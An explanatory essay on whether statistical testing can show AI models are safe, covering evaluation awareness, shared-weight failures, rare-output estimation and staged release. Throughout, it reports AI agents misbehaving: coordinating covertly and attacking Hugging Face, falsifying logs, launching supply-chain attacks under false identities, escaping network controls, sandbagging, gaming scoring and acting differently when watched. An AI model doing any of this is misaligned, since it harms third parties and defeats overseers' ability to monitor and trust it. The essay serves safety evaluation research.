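Such worst-case evidence was possible because each network had only 300 artificial neurons and took five numbers as input, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. An engineer can describe "close and approaching from the left" as a range of those numbers. Nobody can write a similar description of every image that contains a runway, so it isn't clear what to prove about the camera network. Like the proofs about driving rules for cars, the ACAS Xu proofs depend on accurate sensors.

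Developers could instead put a simple monitor beside the network, as Littlewood and Rushby suggest for complex software. At an airport with a radio landing beam, a short program could compare the network's estimate of the runway's position with the beam and warn the pilot if they disagree. But a camera system is most useful at airports without a beam, where the monitor would have nothing to check the estimate against.

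## Do the assumptions of statistical testing hold for AI models?

A neural network that finds runways does one narrow job. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, using tools such as browsers and code editors by themselves over many steps. Developers test these models on thousands of tasks, count the bad outcomes and publish the results for each new model in a report called a system card.

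Getting enough test time is the main obstacle for cars and aircraft, but it is much easier for AI. A developer can run copies of a model at the same time on as many computers as it can afford. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that was enough to run one scenario 10,000 times and a variant of it 20,000 times.

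Testers can also put a model back into the same situation hundreds of times, with one detail changed and no memory of earlier runs, which isn't possible with a human driver. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

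These advantages make it easy to run many tests, but the zero-failure bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that failures are independent, that the system does not change, that testers recognise every failure, and that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

People keep finding new uses for AI models and connecting them to new tools, so a developer's tests can quickly stop reflecting how the models are used. Tasks are also getting longer. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping its instructions at each step, it will do so in about 2% of 20-step tasks and 86% of 2,000-step tasks. Tests that use only short tasks would miss most of these failures. They would also miss harm that builds up from steps that are each acceptable.

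OpenAI says in a post on long-running models that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks. The company paused internal use of one such model after several incidents, then built new tests from those failures. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use, which is evidence that well-chosen tests can predict how safely a model will behave.

Without such a link, the choice of test can change the result a great deal. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 across 25 scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 30% for the same model on a different set of cheating tests. Neither figure is a failure rate in ordinary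 use, because both groups chose situations likely to elicit cheating.

OpenAI addresses this problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and removed the last turn of each conversation. The new model, Astra, then wrote that turn while another model imitated the software tools' responses. A monitoring program looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. If the models were equally prone to such behaviour, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons.

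This is probably the closest an AI test has come to sampling from real use, but the sample covers only OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI says the result is a less direct guide to how customers will fare. People also gave these tasks to older models. They may trust a more capable model with bigger jobs and wider access, which the replayed tasks can't include.

### Every copy has the same weights

Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers learned in training that its behaviour depends on. The weights are therefore a common cause of failure, like a power supply that feeds every channel of a flight computer.

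Suppose 1,000 companies each employ someone to approve invoices, and 1% of such people would fall for a particular fraud. A fraudster who tries it on all of them will succeed at about ten. Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that the model would fall for the fraud. The average loss is the same, but there is a 99% chance that no company loses anything and a 1% chance that they all do.

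According to *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a 2025 update made the model so flattering that the company withdrew it. Millions of separate conversations had the same fault because it came from one training decision.

Shared weights also limit how much repeated tests can show. Ten thousand runs of one scenario give good evidence about that scenario, since a model's answers vary from run to run, but little evidence about others. Suppose a flaw appears in 1 of every 100 kinds of situation. Testers who try 100 kinds at random have a 37% chance of missing it, whether they run each kind once or a thousand times.

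Agents can also affect one another. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI testing organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

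Counting this as 700 independent failures would be a mistake, because most of those agents joined something that others had started, but counting it as one failure would hide how far it spread. The usual formula doesn't account for failures that cause one another.

Identical copies also have a benefit, because a failure in one is a warning about all of them, and a developer can correct them all at once. Teaching one human driver to stop for school buses, by contrast, doesn't improve the others.

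### Models that keep changing

Developers retrain their models often, and even a minor version update can change a model's behaviour substantially. In one of peralice's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. Four days before testing Fable 5.2, peralice had published a finding that models often keep cheating even in obvious tests, but Fable 5.2 did the opposite.

A model's behaviour also changes during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) compares an intermediate version of the o3 model with the released version. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%. In another, where a high test score would stop the model's release, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Testing only the intermediate version would have greatly overestimated the released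 model's misbehaviour in the first scenario and underestimated it in the second.

This is the easiest of the five problems to fix. A developer can freeze a version, test it, release exactly those weights, and restore an old version if the new one is worse. Littlewood advises counting only the tests run since the last change. That is practical for a model that can repeat 54,218 tasks in a short time, but a car would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles again after each change. Keeping everything around the model the same is harder, since a new tool, new instructions or a longer memory can change what an agent does even if its weights stay the same.

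### Failures that nobody notices

A subtly wrong research result is easier to overlook than a car crash because it can look like a good result. No team of people can read hundreds of thousands of long transcripts, so developers mostly use other AI models to grade them.

Suppose a model sabotages 1 task in 10,000, and a grader catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest tasks. In a million tasks, the model will sabotage about 100. The grader will flag about 80 of these and count the other 20 as successes. It will also flag about 1,000 honest tasks, so somebody has to pick out the 80 real cases from more than a thousand flags. A grader trained by the same company on similar data may also share the model's blind spots, much as separately written programs share errors.

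People can misjudge whether a model cheated even when the grader is right. A grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, and peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader because the model's account of its work sounded honest. On closer inspection, the numbers in that account differed from those in the model's code by enough to matter.

Test records can also be false. In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked out how to make the log show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they checked.

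Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is even harder to detect, because a weak result looks the same whether the model couldn't do better or chose not to. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without being caught when researchers told it to try. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI, the company wrote that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Astra's contains less evidence of misbehaviour than its predecessors' did.

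Statistical testing gives better evidence about harms that are easier to detect. OpenAI expects that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions from the actions alone, without reading the chain of thought. If a test finds no deleted databases in 50,000 tasks, that is therefore fairly convincing evidence that the model rarely deletes them. Finding no subtly spoiled safety research in the same test is much less convincing, because a monitor could more easily miss it.

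### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has been measured in AI, though it was only a theoretical worry for most machinery. Models notice inconsistent responses from simulated tools, invented data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that each generation is better at detecting tests. A test that seemed realistic to one model may therefore look artificial to the next.

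In an early study published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI put models in scenarios where acting against the developer's wishes would give them an advantage. In one, an agent can't complete a programming task and might falsely claim that it has. The study measured how often the chain of thought described the situation as a test of alignment. This rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stretch of o3's training that was meant to improve its abilities, came before any safety training, and included no scenarios of this type. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model was not calling everything an alignment test.

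System cards from 2026 show higher rates of evaluation awareness. Anthropic now also looks inside the model for signs of awareness, and an AI judge decides whether they influenced one of the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the resulting figures.

| Model | What the testers counted | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Runs in Apollo's scenarios where the chain of thought mentions a test | 41.1% | 27.7% for GPT-5.5 |
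| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed Codex tasks where the chain of thought shows awareness | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audits where awareness influenced a choice | 43% | 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 |

The rows measure different things, so only the comparisons within each row mean much. Evaluation awareness isn't limited to American companies' models either. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six models with public weights and reports awareness even before developers had trained them to follow instructions. That training strengthened the awareness.

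A model's awareness of being tested matters for safety if it changes the model's behaviour. One way to check is to weaken the internal activity that goes with treating a situation as a test, a technique called steering, and then rerun the test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that when Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes gave more misaligned responses. For Claude Opus 4.6, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases" in cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other tests.

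Anthropic gave two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in the real world than in tests, or it may spot suspicious requests partly by wondering whether they are tests, in which case it would do the same with real requests. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, steering the later Claude Mythos Preview also increased cooperation with misuse but barely changed deception or power-seeking. Even the steered model misbehaved less than unsteered older models.

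These small effects are reassuring only if steering removes awareness. Anthropic found that steering Opus 4.6 made the model write less about being tested but had a much smaller effect on its unspoken awareness. Cheema also criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving almost no estimate of how awareness changes that model's behaviour, although awareness is at its highest level yet.

Another method is to tell the model about the test. In one scenario where a model can cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's cheating rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. This was a quick experiment, and peralice calls it tentative. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a larger study that gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The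 models followed the rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring their answers, by 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

These results suggest that tests make models look safer than they are, but tests can also make them look less safe. In a study published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI test and in similar situations from real Codex use. The test checks whether a model respects a warning, such as a notice that access is denied. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their chains of thought mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real runs.

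A model's behavior depended on what it thought the test was for. When it correctly guessed that it should respect the warning, it did so 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it treated the warning as a trick and respected it only 22.8% of the time. According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test situations to real ones. Still, a tester can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adding a safety margin without knowing whether that awareness makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

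Models' awareness that they are being tested affects even the cleanest results. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. A critic replied in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* that the situation was contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. OpenAI also says that Astra's result doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary in real use. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour but high awareness of testing, and judged that its own results were not substantial evidence either way. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from scenarios about blackmail and murder because the model so often recognised them as tests, as the software developer Simon Willison noted.

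The best evidence on the other side comes from the replayed Codex tasks. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed signs of awareness in its chain of thought, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. So awareness that the models wrote down doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness they didn't write down still could.

### Ordinary errors and strategic misbehaviour

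AI agents make some ordinary errors, such as deleting the wrong folder after misreading a file name. An agent will make such errors about as often in tests as in similar real work, so more testing gives a better estimate of how often they happen. For these errors, statistical testing suits AI models better than cars.

A model that misbehaves only when it judges that nobody is watching is different. The failure rate in tests is then

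chance that it mistakes a test for real use × how often it misbehaves when it thinks it is unobserved.

Suppose an AI model misbehaves only when it thinks it is unobserved, and then in 1 of 100 tasks. If it mistakes 1 test in 1,000 for real use, testers will see about one failure per 100,000 tests, a thousandth of the rate when it thinks it is unobserved. Running more tests will only make that wrong estimate more precise. If the model never mistakes a test for real use, it will never misbehave in testing, however many tests are run. Similarly, the software in some Volkswagen diesel cars turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test, until regulators exposed this in 2015.

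Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but training could produce something similar by accident. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that was trained on a game where it had to collect a coin, always placed at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, and nobody could tell the difference until the coin moved. Similarly, a model that behaves well to score well in graded tests looks the same during training as one that means well.

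There is strong evidence for some steps towards strategic misbehaviour but little for the complete behaviour. Several developers have shown that models recognise when they are being tested. Experiments show that some models then act differently, although the size and direction of the change vary.

Researchers have also caught models secretly misbehaving, mostly in artificial settings. Anthropic found transcripts of models covertly sabotaging AI research that they objected to. In one of Apollo's scenarios, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. Careless slips at the earlier rate would have produced about 34. This suggests that the falsifications were not random, although the explanation may simply have made the model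 more careful. Anthropic warns against inferring motives directly from a model's chain of thought, which may not reflect what drove its behavior.

Nobody has published clear evidence of a model that pursues a hidden goal across many real tasks while behaving well in tests. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a secondhand summary of a METR review, says that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in real use. OpenAI has never seen Astra act as part of a broader harmful plan. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model has no dangerous, coherent goals of its own and couldn't undermine the tests that looked for them. A sceptic adds in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* that OpenAI does not consider reasoning about graders harmful. OpenAI also found that while o3's awareness rose tenfold during training, its rate of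 misaligned actions rose or stayed high in many of the test scenarios, whereas a model that used its awareness to look safe would have misbehaved less.

We would expect a clean test record both from a well-meaning model and from one that successfully hides its behaviour. Monitoring real use gives better evidence, as long as the model doesn't expect to be monitored. But hiding successfully would be hard, because the model would have to recognise nearly every test, and current models often misjudge their situation. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, some wrongly suspected that real work was a test. A model that hid its behaviour this unreliably would probably have left more traces in testing than developers have found so far. This argument will weaken as models improve.

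### Tests that cause harm

A car on a test road has a safety driver who can take the wheel. Nobody can watch tens of thousands of AI agents that closely, and a test of dangerous abilities has to give the agents a chance to use those abilities.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes several models hacking their way out while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. They could obtain the secret code that counted as success, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they got it, so they broke into Hugging Face's servers to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew this was outside their task and unethical. OpenAI had meant to run the test in isolation, but the attack was under way by 11 July, three days after the agents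 sent their first messages, and it did real damage to Hugging Face.

Running many tests then becomes a risk in itself. If 1 run in 10,000 reaches a real outside system, a thousand runs will probably never reach one, but a million will do so about a hundred times. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and now monitors all of Astra's tool use, including during training and testing. It paused any work that didn't meet the new rules.

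The safest solution is to simulate everything outside the model. AISI did this in its hacking exercises, where other AI models played the part of the internet and Astra could reach no real system. But Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and it sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it knew were fake, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. AISI is running further experiments to find out. In earlier incidents, models from other companies mistook parts of a real environment for a simulation and then acted outside the limits of their task.

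## How rare a misbehaviour can tests of an AI model rule out?

If a model's misbehaviour doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching, and the tests resemble real use, the developer's remaining problem is that the test is much smaller than the deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical safety test uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day.

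### A billion conversations a day

Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations and finds no failure. By the zero-failure bound, the failure rate is below 3 per million at 95% confidence. If people then have a billion conversations a day with the model, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a day.

| Test conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the test | Failures a day at that rate |
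|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 per billion | 3 |

Whether 3,000 failures a day are acceptable depends on their consequences. If the model converts ounces to grams wrongly in a recipe, the user notices and asks again. A developer could first release such a model to 1% of users, who would have 10 million conversations a day. A failure rate of 3 per million would then lead to about 30 complaints on the first day, and the developer could correct the model or bring back the old one. For this kind of failure, a million tests without a failure are enough, because the limited release can safely reveal failures too rare for the tests to catch. This works only if users notice the failure and can undo it. If the model misstates the dose of a drug and the user believes it, the first 30 cases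 may go unreported.

Now suppose that a single failure is unacceptable, for example because it would give someone working instructions for a chemical weapon. Showing that the model averages at most one failure a year, at a billion conversations a day, takes 1.1 trillion test conversations without a failure, or three years' worth of use.

The developer can rule out much lower failure rates by testing only conversations in which this failure is possible. If 1 conversation in 100,000 asks for help with a chemical weapon, there are 10,000 such requests a day, or 3.65 million a year. To show that the model gives at most one useful answer a year on average, the developer must test about 11 million such requests and get no useful answer. A computer can run that many tests, though showing a limit of one a century would take 1.1 billion.

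This saving requires the developer to know roughly how common the dangerous requests are, and to word the test requests as people really would. Realistic wording is hard to achieve, because somebody who wants a chemical weapon will keep rewording the request until something works. The model then receives the requests most likely to succeed, so a random sample of ordinary wordings will make it look safer than it is.

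### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from tests in which nothing went wrong. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a prompt that doesn't get a dangerous answer on one try might still get it once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts that both failed to get a dangerous answer can have very different elicitation probabilities, and a higher probability signals greater risk.

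They chose a sentence that contained the dangerous information and calculated how likely the model was to write exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Measuring such a small chance by repeating the prompt would be slow.

They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst of n prompts, the trend they found is

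−log p = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts has a chance of 1 in 10⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and on this trend it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the worst prompt gets the dangerous answer |
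|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 1 in 15 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 1 in 2 |

In this example, the model looked safe in testing, but a billion such prompts would include at least one that gets the dangerous answer in about half of attempts.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had another model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. Using four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they ran tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. They also forecast how many prompts would exceed a set elicitation probability that none had exceeded in the test, and the chance of getting at least one dangerous answer from up to 500,000 prompts. They compared the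 results with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of following the trend in the worst ones.

| What they forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer | 19-fold | 330-fold |

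These are large errors by most standards, but a forecast that is off by a factor of 20 is still useful to a developer who only needs to know whether a failure will happen once a year or thousands of times a day. The typical error for the worst prompt fell from about 100-fold with 100 test prompts to about 20-fold with 1,000. The method underestimated that prompt's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method, so it more often erred on the side of caution.

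The method also worked for misbehaviour that no user asks for. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant. They also gave it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad option, the forecast of its highest probability of choosing that option was off by 14 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

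The forecast fails if a rare kind of prompt gets the dangerous answer for a different reason from the prompts in the test. Suppose that 1 prompt in a million contains an odd string of characters that gets the dangerous answer every time. A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain none of them, and the trend in the table above will look just as smooth. Extrapolating that trend would give fewer than 1 prompt in a billion that succeeds more than half the time, when the true figure is about 1,000 in a billion. Forecasting car crashes from near-misses has the same weakness when the driving software can't recognise an overturned lorry.

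Jones and colleagues also assumed that prompts after release come from the same mix as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt. They checked their method only on deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They write that going from a thousand prompts to a billion takes only slightly more extrapolation on the graph, but nobody has confirmed that the trend continues that far. They also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability after release, which would let a developer see the risk growing before the first dangerous answer.

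### Outputs too rare to sample

Another line of research estimates the chance of an output too rare to appear in a test of practical size. Wu and Hilton (2024) started it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using tiny models with one, two and four layers. They chose single words or word fragments that a model would produce for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs, and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model. They checked the estimates against the results of running each model on 4.3 billion inputs.

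Wu and Hilton's best methods used importance sampling, as accelerated driving simulations do, and searched for inputs that push the model towards the chosen word. These methods beat random sampling and the other methods the pair tried, but need to find at least one input that produces the word. If a model misbehaves only when it receives a long password, the search will probably never find the password, and the method will estimate the risk as zero.

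The alternative doesn't need an example of the misbehaviour. Wu and Hilton split the model's internal state into two parts and paired the first part from each run with the second part from every run, so 65,536 runs gave 4.3 billion combinations. Similarly, suppose that a town floods only when heavy rain and a high tide coincide. Pairing every day's rain with every day's tide would turn 1,000 days of records into a million artificial days, some of which would flood even if no real day did. The estimate is right only if the two parts are independent. If the same storms bring rain and push up the tide, the artificial days will contain too few floods.

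Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that in language models this error mostly goes the other way, making rare outputs look too common. They also objected to how Wu and Hilton scored their methods. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates using the true probabilities, partly to deal with estimates of zero, but a developer testing a real model wouldn't know those probabilities.

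Their own method works in stages. It starts with many internal states, keeps those that come closest to producing the rare output, makes variations on them, and again keeps the closest. If 1 in 10 gets through each of nine stages, the chance of the output is 1 in a billion, although no stage involves estimating a chance smaller than 1 in 10. To make realistic variations, the method relies on a statistical description of the model's normal internal states, so the estimate will be wrong if that description leaves out unusual ones.

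When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, their method did better than the older combining method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. For an output that must never appear, a developer would probably prefer the method that overestimates, and accept some false alarms.

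These experiments cover only single words from small models, and a company could block a forbidden word with a simple filter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for estimating the chance of whole harmful answers. The method alters a model's internal activity to make a deliberately unsafe version, collects answers from that version, and weights them by how likely the original model was to give them. With 500 answers, it can estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. Measuring that chance to within 20% by ordinary sampling would take about 960,000 answers.

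The method works well only if the unsafe version misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the original model's rare harmful answers are polite and technical, and the unsafe version's are all crude and angry, the 500 answers will contain few like the original's and the estimate will usually be too low. The method also gives the risk for only one prompt at a time. Jones and colleagues suggested using importance sampling to get the elicitation probabilities they need, and this method could supply them, but the forecast for a whole deployment would then depend on the assumptions of both methods.

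### How few runs show a common failure

By contrast, a small test is enough to show that a failure is common. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release and published the test in September 2026 as *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The test used 100 simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI ran each exercise five times, for up to 200 turns each time, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

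According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), in 29.2% of runs GPT-6 Astra tried to put malicious code into open-source software outside the exercise, which strangers might then install. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. In a typical case, Astra noticed that part of the target system had the same name as a public software project, wrote and tested an attack, opened an account under a false identity, and asked the project's maintainer to accept its code.

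If the runs are independent, a share p measured in n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For Astra this is √(0.292 × 0.708/500), or about 2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way. The table uses the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small shares.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attack, out of about 500 | 146 (29.2%) | about 31 (6.3%) |
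| 95% interval if all runs are independent | 25% to 33% | 4.5% to 9% |
| 95% interval if each exercise counts only once | 21% to 39% | 3% to 13% |

The last row covers the case where five runs of one exercise give no more information than a single run, which leaves a sample of 100. Even then the two intervals don't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the models.

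AISI could have learned much of this from a far smaller test. Nine independent runs at Astra's rate, or 47 at Sol's, have a 95% chance of containing at least one attack. About 40 runs of each model would have an 80% chance of showing that Astra's rate is higher than Sol's. Having the same chance of showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles of driving.

Small samples can also show whether a remedy works. In the ten exercises where Astra had attacked most often in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it attacked in 4 of 49. The intervals are 39% to 65% and 3% to 19%, so the sentence clearly reduced the attacks but did not eliminate them.

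AISI also has evidence from outside a simulation. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's account of a single hacking exercise that it ran 122 times on several models with a live internet connection. In 10 of those runs, or 8% (interval 4.5% to 14%), a model acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions.

The confidence intervals account only for chance, not for the choice of exercises, which can matter more. In the earlier version of the simulation reported in Astra's system card, the model attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, well outside the interval of 25% to 33%. AISI then made the simulation more realistic. Some runs also reached their limit while the model was still trying to open an account, so longer runs might have contained more attacks.

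Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later ran the same kind of test on eight models:

| Model | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The figures for Astra and Sol are close to the first ones, which suggests that the result is repeatable. The results with no attacks are much weaker evidence. If Opus 5.5 had no attacks in 500 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Even that bound may not apply to real work, because the newer Anthropic models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test. In the same study, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers had added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to its notes. The interval for that rate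 is 4% to 30%, and a developer doesn't need a larger sample to conclude that the warning is unreliable.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for presenting Astra as much better behaved than Sol without mentioning such findings in the launch announcement. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 real tasks, Astra had fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol, but this doesn't rule out rare attacks. If 1 real task in 100,000 resembles AISI's exercises, a replay of that size would have an 85% chance of containing no such attack, even if Astra attacked in 29.2% of those tasks. If customers gave it 10 million tasks a day, about 100 would be of this kind, and with the safeguards off Astra would attempt an attack in about 29 of them.

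## What do AI developers and researchers want in addition to testing?

Even a replay of 54,218 real tasks can miss a danger that would come up every day in wider use. Some people want to deal with such dangers by releasing models gradually and correcting mistakes as they appear. Others want companies to argue for safety from several kinds of evidence, or to prove mathematically that a system can't do certain things. Some researchers doubt that companies will reach a high standard of evidence in time by any method.

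### Correcting mistakes as they appear

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes when no small group of decisions matters much, so only a model's average behaviour matters. When people start using a translation app for a new dialect, for example, it may do badly for a while. The developer then retrains it on the new cases, and the total harm is small. Nobody has to foresee rare situations, because the developer can learn from them as they happen.

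Christiano expresses this as a formula. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the model makes before retraining can take a mistake into account, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to lose no more, compared with an aligned model, than a constant times

ρk√T.

Suppose that a coding assistant's worst mistake wastes $10 of a programmer's time, and that k is 100. If the constant is 1, the limit over a million decisions is $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The limit per decision shrinks because √T grows more slowly than T. Christiano says researchers can prove such a limit only for kinds of learning simpler than neural networks, but he expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

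The limit is useful only if ρk, the damage a model can do before retraining, is small and AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people. In an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026, an agent that was supposed to be offline got around the network controls and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. If 1,000 agents each act every ten seconds, they take 900,000 actions in two and a half hours, and the stakes are low only if those actions together can't do serious harm.

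Developers can lower the stakes by restricting what a model can do. An agent that pays invoices is much less dangerous if each payment is delayed a day so that someone can cancel it. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes moving each model from isolated research to use by its own staff and then to customers, with a safety review before each step. The company has also scaled up training in stages. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned run while it studied smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

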